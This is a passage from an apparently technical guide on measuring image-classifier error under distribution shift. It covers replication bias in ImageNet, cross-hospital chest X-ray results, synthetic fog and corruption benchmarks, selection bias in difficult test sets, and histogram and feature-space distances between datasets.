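Choosing different correctly labelled images changed the average score by about 14 points, enough to turn a large drop into a small gain. Many teams discard images on which their annotators disagree. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it tends to remove half-hidden pedestrians and dirty signs, which will appear in operation. Teams should report how many images they discarded for this reason and, ideally, have an expert label a sample of them to measure the classifier's error rate on them too.

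### Biased selection as an explanation

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matched ImageNet set was harder than the original because of an error in the matching. Votes from ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, while the ImageNet images had already passed a similar check years before. If a candidate and an ImageNet image both get eight votes out of ten, the candidate's score is therefore more likely to be an overestimate.

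They compare this to matching coins. Suppose every coin in one pile always lands heads and the coins in another pile are fair. Someone tosses each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. Nobody can tell these coins from the rigged ones by their original tosses, but only about half of them will land heads on the next toss.

Engstrom and colleagues also analyzed a simplified model of the selection process. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the selection frequencies in the new set follows the intended distribution, and the rest follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. The constants α and β describe how the candidates' frequencies are spread. If both are 2, the intended share is 10/14, or 71%, with ten workers and 40/44, or 91%, with forty. No finite number of workers removes the bias completely. The real data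 behaved the same way. When they repeated the matching with five of the original workers' votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings by showing each of the new images and a sample of the old ones to 40 new workers. The old images now had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the original workers had rated the new ones slightly higher. They then reweighted the images by these ratings to estimate how accurate the classifiers would have been if the new images had been as easy to recognise as the old ones. This reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Some of the same bias remained because even 40 votes per image are noisy. Correcting for the noise with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

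The slope of the line also fell, from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. It is therefore no longer clear that later classifiers improve more on the new images than on the old. This weakens the evidence against tuning, but there is still no sign of the diminishing returns that heavy tuning would cause.

The correction attributes most of the drop to images that people also find less clear, but it doesn't change the measured scores, and PNASNet still mislabeled 27.8% of the new images. Neither study can show which mix of clear and unclear images is closer to that of a real application. A team building a matched test set can avoid a mismatch by having one group of annotators select the images and a second group check that the old and new sets match.

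### Newer networks on the new ImageNet images

The networks in these two studies are now old, but the drop also appears in newer ones. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labelled training set. CLIP was 76.2% accurate on the old images and 70.1% on the new ones. ResNet-101, which was trained on that set, was also 76.2% accurate on the old images but only 64.3% on the new ones. Two networks with equal scores on the old test set can therefore differ by almost 6 points on a new one if they were trained on different data.

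Two years later, the largest network in *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) reached 86.5% on the old images and 78.4% on the new ones. Both figures are well above PNASNet's, and the drop of 8.1 points is smaller. But the error rate rose from 13.5% to 21.6%, the same 1.6-fold increase as for PNASNet. The new images have been public since 2019, so for any network pre-trained on web images after that date, the team should first check whether the pre-training data includes them.

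### When changed labelling rules look like a shift

Two test sets can differ in their labels as well as their images, and Engstrom and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the remaining 3.6 points. The original ImageNet images met the first annotators' criteria and were judged again by the replication's workers, whereas the new images only had to satisfy the second group. If the two groups understood some classes differently, the old images would be clearer examples. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure this effect, but some misunderstandings were easy to see. For example, Recht and colleagues found that workers often confused the class "nail", the metal fastener, with fingernails.

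Driving datasets often have written labeling rules, but the rules still differ between datasets. Suppose the old rules label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, and the new rules label them as a cyclist. Such people appear in 3% of the images in both test sets, and the network answers "pedestrian" for 95% of them. These images add 0.15 percentage points (0.05 × 3%) to the error rate under the old rules and at least 2.85 points (0.95 × 3%) under the new ones. The error rate therefore rises by at least 2.7 points, even though the roads, cameras and network are the same.

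To separate the two effects, a team can mix a random sample of old images with the new ones and have the same annotators label everything under the new rules, without telling them which images are which. It then calculates:

effect of labelling = (error on old images with new labels) − (error on old images with old labels)

effect of images = (error on new images with new labels) − (error on old images with new labels)

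Suppose the error is 2.0% on the old images with their old labels, 4.7% on the same images with new labels, and 6.0% on the new images. Of the 4-point rise, 2.7 points come from the labelling and 1.3 from the images. Someone must still decide which labelling rules are right for the system. If the car's planning software is designed to assume that people with bicycles move at cycling speed, the old rules are better and the 2.7 points are not a safety problem. If the software needs the new distinction, the 2.7 points are real errors and the team has to relabel the training set.

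### Driving images from other places and conditions

A copy of the old test set shows how fragile a score is, but a safety engineer usually wants to know what happens under conditions that the system will actually meet. The cut-outs that Diet and colleagues made at the car-parts supplier Continental are a useful example. They took about 25,000 training images and 4,867 test images from BDD100K, a dataset of drives in US cities, with seven classes such as car, pedestrian and traffic sign. They then assembled further test sets from other sources:

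- KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany with a different camera.
- A Canadian dataset of winter driving, mostly in snowfall.
- "Corner cases", meaning unusual members of known classes, such as concrete mixers and people sitting or bending.
- The normal test images with simulated rain or fog, each at two strengths.

The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three networks tested. The German, Canadian and corner-case sets have only two classes, pedestrians and vehicles, so they need a two-class baseline.

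| Test set | Classes | Images | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 | 4,867 | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Light fog, simulated | 7 | 4,867 | 91.2% | 8.8% |
| Light rain, simulated | 7 | 4,867 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Heavy fog, simulated | 7 | 4,867 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| Heavy rain, simulated | 7 | 4,867 | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Normal, two classes only | 2 | part of the above | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Germany | 2 | 1,517 | 96.5% | 3.5% |
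| Canadian winter | 2 | 2,000 | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Corner cases | 2 | 438 | 89.5% | 10.5% |

The network did slightly better on the German images from KITTI, even though they came from a new country and a new camera, so images from a new source are not always harder. The US images may have been more difficult because they include night drives and bad weather. A team that had tested only on KITTI could have claimed that its network works well in new surroundings, when the result may just reflect easy images.

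Snow raised the error rate by about half, from 4.9% to 7.2%. The network had already been trained on 1,950 images with snow, so the increase comes from unfamiliar roads and heavier snow. It had been trained on only 36 images with fog. Corner cases roughly doubled the error rate, but there were only 438 of these images, so the 95% confidence interval extends almost 3 percentage points either way. The simulated conditions raised the error rate the most, though these results don't show whether a rain filter is a good substitute for real rain.

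All of these error rates would probably be higher in a real car, because Diet and colleagues left out objects less than 30 pixels wide, most of them distant, and removed partly hidden vehicles and signs. They also collected 500 images of things that belong to none of the classes, including traffic cones, bins and animals. The table excludes these images because any label the network gives them is wrong.

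### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In medicine, the new source is usually another hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

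The network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The higher figure came partly from using an X-ray's source to predict pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so calling every Mount Sinai image pneumonia would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of the images.

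They tested this explanation by varying the pneumonia rate in the images from the two training hospitals. When the rates were equal, performance in Indiana was consistent with performance at the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the score rose on test images from the training hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

Pooling data from several sites therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work at a new one, and a test set from the same pool won't reveal the problem. The same could happen with a driving dataset in which most images of cyclists come from one city and one type of camera. A simple precaution is to compare class frequencies across sources before training. If they differ a lot, the team should also report performance within each source, where recognizing the source doesn't help the classifier.

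The drop in performance depended on which outside hospital supplied the test images, as it did in Camelyon17. Networks trained on images from NIH alone or Mount Sinai alone did significantly worse on the other hospital's images, but not on Indiana's.

### When the old score predicts the new one

New labelled images are expensive, so it would help to predict a classifier's accuracy on them from its accuracy on the old images. The straight lines that Recht and colleagues fitted suggest that this is possible, but the lines can't hold at every accuracy. The CIFAR-10 line predicts that a classifier with 100% accuracy on the old images would have only 96.3% on the new ones, and that a classifier with 40% on the old images would have a negative accuracy on the new ones.

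A better fit comes from a probit scale, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why it might work. Each image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns standard deviations back into probabilities. Averaging over the images gives:

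accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Two test sets that differ only in μ and σ then give a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

Here u = √(σ_old² + 1) / √(σ_new² + 1) and v = (μ_old − μ_new) / √(σ_new² + 1). If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, u is 1 and v is negative, so every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale.

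The CIFAR-10 results come close to this. The best network moves from 2.14 to 1.70, ResNet-110 from 1.51 to 1.05, and the random-features classifier from 0.97 to 0.46. Each loses between 0.44 and 0.51, although their losses in accuracy range from 2.9 to 15.4 points. On this view, the best network was not much more robust than the others. It had fewer images near the borderline, so the same increase in difficulty made it misclassify fewer additional images. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

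Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on the shifted distribution against its accuracy on the original one, with both axes on a probit scale. The points lay close to a line for several variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for satellite images and for the wildlife photographs of iWildCam. The line usually stayed the same when they changed the network design, the settings or the amount of training data. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tumour images of Camelyon17.

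Other researchers have found cases in which the line breaks down or even slopes the wrong way:

- Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, trained many networks on data including Camelyon17 and encouraged them to rely on different features. Among these, higher accuracy on familiar data could go with lower accuracy on new data. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a range of networks.
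- Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training set can reverse the trend if the images also contain many irrelevant features. A network can use those features to memorise the wrong labels, and they mislead it when the images change. More training data did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.
- Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, question the benchmarks themselves. If a shift really breaks a shortcut, such as recognising the hospital, then the classifiers that depend on the shortcut should do well on the old data and badly on the new. A strong upward line suggests that the benchmark doesn't include such a shift, so it can't show whether a classifier depends on shortcuts.

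The last argument matters most for safety. An upward line across several public datasets doesn't show that a classifier is free of shortcuts, because those datasets may not include images on which a shortcut would fail. The X-ray network scored highest on the data where its shortcut worked.

Even where an upward trend exists, it predicts small differences in accuracy poorly. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared 3,000 versions of the vision transformer, a network design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They drew 1,000 versions from each of three large trained networks and tested them on ImageNet and eight shifted datasets, including sketches, artistic renderings and corrupted photographs. Within each group of 1,000, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst versions averaged 1.39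 percentage points on ImageNet and 3.80 on the shifted data, where it was as large as 11.85. The gap generally grew as corruptions became more severe.

Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy is not a very good indicator of accuracy under shift. This is compatible with the line that Miller and colleagues found, because a trend can be very clear across classifiers that range from 20% to 80% and still be of little help in choosing between two that score 80% and 81%. Ho and colleagues' results may not carry over fully to networks trained separately, because each version inherited its weights from one of the three large networks. Wider versions, with longer vectors for each patch, generally did better on shifted data, so a developer with several near-equal candidates can also consider their width.

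### Choosing a network and stating an error rate

Most of this evidence supports using the old test set to rank classifiers that were trained on the same data and clearly differ in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, none of the 34 classifiers moved more than four places in the ranking between the old and new test sets. On ImageNet, PNASNet fell from first to third, but its new accuracy matched the new leader's to one decimal place, at 72.2%, so a team that had chosen it from the old scores would have lost almost no accuracy.

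The exceptions are comparisons between networks that have nearly equal scores, were pre-trained on different data or rely on a shortcut to different degrees. Developers often face these comparisons late in a project. In these cases, it is safer to use the old test set only to shortlist networks, and then to compare those networks on labelled images from the intended conditions. If the team uses these images to choose a network, it needs another set to measure that network's error rate, or it will repeat the tuning problem on the new data.

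Error rates changed even when the ranking of classifiers did not. PNASNet was still among the best three classifiers on the new images, but its error rate was 63% higher than on the old test set. A team can use a fitted line to predict another classifier's error rate on the new images, but only after labelling those images and testing several classifiers on them. The line holds only for that pair of test sets, so there is no reason to expect the same slope or drop in accuracy if the system moves to a different country or gets a different camera.

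## Testing on degraded and deliberately difficult images

A test set from a new source usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. If a network makes more errors on Canadian winter images, the cause may be the snow, the roads or the camera. Such sets also contain few images of the worst conditions, because dense fog is rare and hard to film. An engineer can test how much fog a classifier tolerates by adding fog to existing test images in measured steps and plotting the error rate at each step. A team can also collect images that it expects the classifier to get wrong. Both methods find weaknesses that an ordinary test set would miss, but neither measures how often the classifier will make errors in operation.

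### Plotting error against severity

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the changes from the ODD. If the ODD allows fog with at least 100 metres of visibility, test fog down to 100 metres and somewhat beyond, since the weather can worsen during a journey. Include camera faults such as blur and dirt on the lens.
2. Set the levels in physical units, such as metres of visibility, so that someone can compare them with weather records.
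3. Apply every level to the same images and change nothing else.
4. Calculate the error rate for each class at each level, with a confidence interval.
5. Mark the level at which the upper end of the interval crosses the error limit.

For fog, most physics-based simulators use Koschmieder's law, which mixes the colour of each pixel with the colour of the fog:

foggy colour = t × clear colour + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−βd)

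Here d is the distance to the object in that pixel, and the attenuation coefficient β describes how thick the fog is. Visibility is roughly 3/β, the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) choose a visibility, convert it to β, and use a neural network to estimate d for each pixel.

Words like "light" and "heavy" are too imprecise to replace numbers. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) sets β at 0.03 for light fog, 0.06 for moderate fog and 0.09 for heavy fog. If these values are per metre, as is usual, visibility in the light fog is about 100 metres, and a sign 50 metres away keeps only 22% of its contrast in the light fog and about 1% in the heavy fog.

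The third step is easiest in a simulator. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of about 660 simulated driving scenes, repeats each scene in different weather without moving any object. Using the same images at every level also makes the comparison more precise, because it removes chance differences between samples.

Here is an invented result for 10,000 traffic signs, 1,000 of them stop signs, with an error limit of 3%:

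| Visibility | Stop signs missed | All signs mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 400 m | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 200 m | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| 100 m | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 50 m | 15.0% | 5.2% |

Across all signs, the classifier stays within the limit down to 100 metres, but for stop signs alone it exceeds the limit somewhere between 200 and 100 metres. At 200 metres, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for stop signs is about 2.7%, so the team can claim that the classifier stays within the limit down to that level. With only 300 stop signs, the upper end would be 3.4%, and the team could claim this only down to 400 metres.

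### ImageNet-C and the problem with averages

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made the method standard. The paper introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. A classifier's corruption error is the sum of its error rates at the five levels of one corruption, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions.

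ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, meaning that its error rate on degraded images is on average about three-quarters of AlexNet's. On clean images, its error rate is 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. The improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 was therefore proportionally smaller on degraded images than on clean ones.

The score is useful for comparing research networks, but it leaves out information a safety engineer needs. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 10% at all five levels, and another has 5% at the first four and 30% at the last. Both have the same corruption error, although only the second deteriorates sharply. The levels are also only numbers from one to five, so the engineer can't look up how often level-three fog occurs on a given road.

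### Lohn's ten manipulations

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, plotted whole curves instead of averages. His question was whether neural networks are brittle, which he defined as working well within some bounds and breaking readily outside them. He altered 1,000 random ImageNet images in ten ways, each at ten levels:

- three kinds of blur and three kinds of noise
- darkening and brightening
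- covering part of the image with one square of up to 150 pixels per side, or with many small patches of about the same total area

He then tested five networks, including ResNet-50 and two versions of an older design called VGG, without retraining them.

Accuracy mostly fell gradually, but the shape of the curve depended on the manipulation. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off well above random guessing. The VGG networks were comparatively stable when Lohn changed the brightness, while the Inception and Xception networks were comparatively stable under noise. A network's result for one kind of degradation is therefore a poor guide to its result for another.

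All five networks lost more accuracy from many small patches, which Lohn compares to snow, than from one large square covering about the same share of the image. A team testing a classifier on partly hidden objects should therefore include scattered flakes or dirt as well as a single obstacle. Lohn increased the side of the square in equal steps along the horizontal axis, so a square with half the maximum side covered only a quarter of the maximum area. This alone makes the accuracy curve fall slowly at first and faster later.

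Lohn concluded that the networks were less brittle than critics claimed, but much too error-prone for critical systems even on clean images. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time still failed on more than one image in a hundred, orders of magnitude more than safety standards usually allow. His conclusion about brittleness has less support than the one about error rates, because he didn't test people on the altered images, and with 1,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends up to 3 percentage points either way, too wide to detect small early drops in accuracy.

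### Acceptable failure rates by degree of departure

Since accuracy declines by degrees, Lohn proposed setting an acceptable failure rate for each degree of departure from the training data. He suggested five degrees, from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of distribution. Certifiers would estimate how often the system meets each degree and match this to the performance required there. The following numbers are invented:

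| Degree | Share of operating images | Acceptable error rate | Contribution to overall error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Near | 8% | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| Somewhat out | 1.5% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Far | 0.4% | 10% | 0.04 |
| Very far | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05 |

The overall error rate is 0.25%. One image in a thousand is very far from the training data, and these images account for a fifth of all errors. Estimating how common they are therefore matters as much as measuring the error rate on them.

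The weak point is how to assign an image to a degree of departure. Lohn mentions several mathematical distances but thinks that certifiers may have to rely on judgement. His experiment also suggests that if the same network tolerates blur but fails under noise, a single scale will put images with very different error rates into the same degree. Separate scales for fog, darkness and blur avoid this problem, but they leave out combinations, such as fog at night.

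### Failure points in CNS-Bench

A gradual curve for 1,000 images doesn't mean that the classifier fails gradually on any one of them. Each image gets either a right label or a wrong one, and the average declines smoothly if different images fail at different levels. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, record the failure point of each image, which is the smallest severity at which the classifier mislabels it:

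failure point = min { s : f(x_s) ≠ y }

Here x_s is the image at severity s and y is its correct label.

Testers can convert a classifier's failure point in fog into a distance and compare it with the car's stopping distance. Suppose a classifier recognises a certain sign only when at least 10% of its contrast gets through the fog. By Koschmieder's law, the sign must then be within 2.3/β metres, where β is the fog's extinction coefficient per metre. That is 77 metres for β = 0.03 and 38 metres for β = 0.06. The real recognition distance may be shorter, because a distant sign also covers fewer pixels.

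Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a program that creates pictures from text, to generate more realistic images than simple filters produce. For each class and each change, they trained a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that shifts the program's output from "a picture of a jeep" towards "a picture of a jeep in heavy snow". They multiplied these weights by a number s to set the strength of the change, where s = 0 leaves the picture unaltered. The adapter is inactive during the first quarter of the generation process, when the program determines the layout, so the jeep stays roughly the same as the snow gets heavier.

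The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes. Six are weather or air conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoons and tattoos. The table gives error rates for four of the more than 40 classifiers tested, averaged over all 14 changes and calculated from the published accuracies.

| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
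| ResNet-50 | 9% | 11% | 15% | 20% | 28% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7% | 8% | 11% | 15% | 21% |
| CLIP, large version | 13% | 13% | 14% | 15% | 18% |
| DINOv2, large version | 8% | 8% | 9% | 11% | 14% |

ResNet-50's error rate tripled, while CLIP's rose by less than half. CLIP had the highest error rate of the four models on unaltered images and the second lowest at the strongest setting. A team that compared these two only on unaltered or mildly altered images would choose ResNet-50, which does worse in severe conditions.

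Failures in snow accumulated gradually, while many failures for the cartoon style came suddenly around s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have begun to label the cartoon-style images "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. If so, these failures are partly due to the choice of classes.

Generated images need checking because some no longer show the object. Dünkel and colleagues used an automatic filter that removed 88% of these images but also 12% of the good ones. An earlier type of filter, based on CLIP alone, removed 36% of the good images, including many difficult ones, which made the classifiers look more robust than they were. A check of the final set found that about 1% of its images still didn't show the right class. This hardly matters when error rates are around 20%, but it makes the benchmark useless for verifying an error rate of 0.1%.

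### Corruptions that the network has already seen

CLIP's flat curve may partly reflect its training data, since web images include many snow scenes and cartoons. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same problem affects ImageNet-C. Blur and noise were new to networks trained only on ImageNet, but networks trained on huge web collections have already seen blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that they can cope with something unfamiliar.

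Li and colleagues searched the LAION web collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. They also measured each test set's Fréchet inception distance from LAION, which is how far apart two sets of images lie in feature space. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new test set, LAION-C. LAION-C uses six highly artificial distortions, such as replacing small tiles with other pictures or covering the object with stickers, each at five levels.

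Distortions this strong might destroy the information needed to recognize the object. To check, Li and colleagues trained one large network on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the sticker images and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics, which shows that much of the information remained. A safety team should make a similar check at its highest severity, for instance by asking people to label the images. If nobody can see a pedestrian in the fog, the pedestrian is still a hazard, but more training won't help, and the remedy is a lower speed or another sensor.

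Whether the network should be trained on a degradation before being tested on it depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the ODD includes fog, the developers ought to train on foggy images, and the test measures how well that training worked. If the claim is that the classifier copes with conditions nobody foresaw, tests on degradations it saw in training provide no evidence. Using the same fog program to alter both the training and the test images is a problem for the same reason as in the earlier example of roadsides drawn by a game engine.

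### Building a test set to expose failures

Severity curves cover only the changes that someone thought to include. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, describe a process for finding what a test set lacks. It borrows from software testing, where a good test case is one that is likely to reveal a fault:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of ODD conditions the test set contains, and identify the kind of fault it can reveal.
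2. Apply the measure. If the result is below the target, add new images.
3. Measure the classifier's performance on the new images. If it drops, the images have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.
4. Repeat with another measure to look for other kinds of fault.

One test used a network for recognising stop signs and a German dataset with 43 classes of traffic sign. The false negative rate was 3.33% on the original test images. Synthetic snow was then added because the conditions covered did not include snow, and the rate rose to 32.6%. A runtime monitor, which rejects images unlike the training data, reduced the rate to 7.9% on the snowy images it accepted. That figure means little without the share of images rejected, because a car still needs to know whether a rejected image contains a stop sign.

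In another test, they altered images to activate combinations of neurons that the original test images had not. The network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in these images. Such images may not resemble anything a camera would record, and Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether artificial cases can occur within the ODD.

Their other case was a network that marks railway track in images from trains and trams. It assigns a class to every pixel, so they measured mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the area where the network's marking and the correct marking overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and the results are averaged over the classes. On 1,000 test images, the mean fell from 57.68% to 43.87% with synthetic fog and to less than 5% with random noise added to the pixels.

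The railway test set contained at least one image for 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels. Fog was not among the labels, so its absence didn't lower the coverage score. A coverage figure therefore depends on which conditions are listed. It also counts a pair as covered even if only one image shows it. A report should include the list of conditions and the number of images for each.

### Synthetic fog and real fog

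Sahu and Carlan intended the process for newly collected images but used synthetic ones to save effort, and they leave open whether synthetic images are good enough. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They compared each network's score on images given ImageNet-C's corruptions at the middle severity to its score on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

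| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute on average, but the figures for fog support the objection. With a correlation of 0.349, scores on synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores on real fog, and pictures of frost predicted the real-fog scores better than synthetic fog did. Even a perfect correlation would not give the error rate in real fog.

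The way the fog is simulated may be part of the trouble. ImageNet-C overlays a random cloud pattern that ignores distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first. Simulators that use distance are more realistic, but Mohamed and Huang point out that some left distant regions completely clear, because the laser sensor that measured distance didn't reach that far, and that others gave the fog a blue or green tint. People preferred Mohamed and Huang's images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. Their preference is weaker evidence of realism than similar error rates on the simulated images and in real fog would be.

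In their experiments, detectors trained first on synthetic fog and then on real fog, with the usual settings, did worse in real fog than detectors trained on real fog alone. Adapting the network faster to the real images turned this disadvantage into a small gain. A network can therefore learn things from synthetic fog that are wrong for real fog, and it may score higher on a synthetic fog test because of them.

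Mohamed and Huang note that real fog also changes what is in the scene, since fewer vehicles and pedestrians are on the streets and drivers switch on their lights. A test that changes only the fog isolates its effect but leaves these changes out. Dünkel and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their generated weather with real photographs of bad weather. Their classifier was about 95% accurate up to s = 1.5 and then declined, but it was less accurate on the real photographs throughout. They attribute this to other differences in the photographs, such as image quality, which can also occur in the images a system receives in operation.

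A team can use a small set of real images to calibrate the simulated severity scale. *Worsening Perception* (2021), which simulates water droplets on a camera lens, uses detection results from real bad weather to find the simulated severity that causes the same loss of performance. For fog, a team could photograph a few hundred objects at a measured visibility of 100 metres and compare the classifier's error rate on those photographs with its error rate on images simulated at the same visibility. If the classifier mislabels 8% of the real objects and 5% of the simulated ones, the simulated curve underestimates the error rate at that point, and the team shouldn't use it to set a limit. The match may not hold for a different network, so the team should repeat the comparison after retraining.

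Without such a comparison, a synthetic curve can still show which classes fail first and which conditions most need real images. A steep rise under synthetic fog is a good reason to film in real fog, though a flat curve does little to justify skipping it.

### Error rates on images chosen for difficulty

The stop-sign network's 32.6% applies to a test set in which every image has synthetic snow. Even if real snow had exactly the same effect, the false negative rate in operation would depend on how often it snows. If 2% of the stop signs that the car passes are in snow, and the original 3.33% holds for the others, the rate is:

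0.98 × 3.33% + 0.02 × 32.6% = 3.9%

If 20% of images are snowy, the overall error rate is 9.2%. A team that pooled equal numbers of clear and snowy images would report 18%, which reflects only the team's choice of mixture. The 32.6% error rate on simulated snow is also doubtful as an estimate for real snow, because real snowfall raised the error rate of Continental's network by only about half, though that network had some snow in its training set.

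Choosing test images by whether the classifier fails on them distorts the measured error rate, even within one condition. Suppose a team collects 1,000 images of stop signs in snow and the classifier misses 100 of them, or 10%. If the team keeps those 100 as useful test cases, along with only 100 of the others, the classifier misses 50% of the resulting set. To avoid this, the team should set aside a random sample of the snow images before looking at any results, and estimate the error rate in snow from that sample alone.

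The same selection makes later versions of the network look better than they are. If a retrained version also misses 10% of signs in snow, but not exactly the same ones, it will correctly label some of the 100 images that the old version missed. The team would then measure an improvement even though the error rate hasn't changed. The team can check whether an improvement is real by testing both versions on the random sample, provided that it hasn't used those images for training.

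Deliberately difficult images are most useful for finding faults, which takes far fewer images than measuring an error rate. If the classifier misses a stop sign in a single clear photograph taken in light snow, the team knows that the weakness exists. The team can then collect more images like it, find out how common such conditions are, and decide whether to retrain the network or remove snow from the ODD.

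## Measuring the distance between two datasets and what it says about error

A severity curve has a scale because somebody chose the amount of fog, but images collected in operation come without one. A team with 10,000 of them may see that they look different from the test images, but it can't tell how different they are or whether the error rate it measured still holds. Researchers have proposed many distances to measure this difference, each a single number calculated from two sets of images. Most need no labels, so they take little work compared with a new test. A team can use them to detect that two datasets differ, but none of them determines how much the error rate changes from one to the other.

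### How to calculate a distance

The simplest distances compare pixel histograms. A program counts how many pixels have each brightness value v from 0 to 255 and divides by the number of pixels, which gives proportions P(v) for one image or dataset and Q(v) for the other. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, compare the proportions in three ways:

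overlap = Σ min(P(v), Q(v))

relative entropy = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

Bhattacharyya distance = −ln Σ √(P(v) × Q(v))

Identical histograms have an overlap of 1 and a value of 0 on the other two measures. Relative entropy becomes infinite if Q lacks a brightness value that P contains, so Sikar and Garcez add a small constant to each count. All three measures ignore where the pixels are. Shuffling the pixels of a stop sign image turns it into coloured noise but doesn't change its histogram.

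Distances in feature space take more account of what an image shows. The Fréchet distance summarises each dataset by the mean m of its feature vectors and by their covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary together:

Fréchet distance = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Two datasets with equal means and covariances have a distance of zero, however much they differ in other ways, so a small cluster of unusual images can go unnoticed. The most common feature vector for this purpose has 2,048 entries, so there are about two million different covariances to estimate. With only a few thousand images, the estimated distance tends to be too large.

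Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of images within each dataset with the similarity between the datasets. The similarity κ of two vectors a and b is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

κ(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

MMD² = (average κ within set 1) + (average κ within set 2) − 2 × (average κ between the sets)

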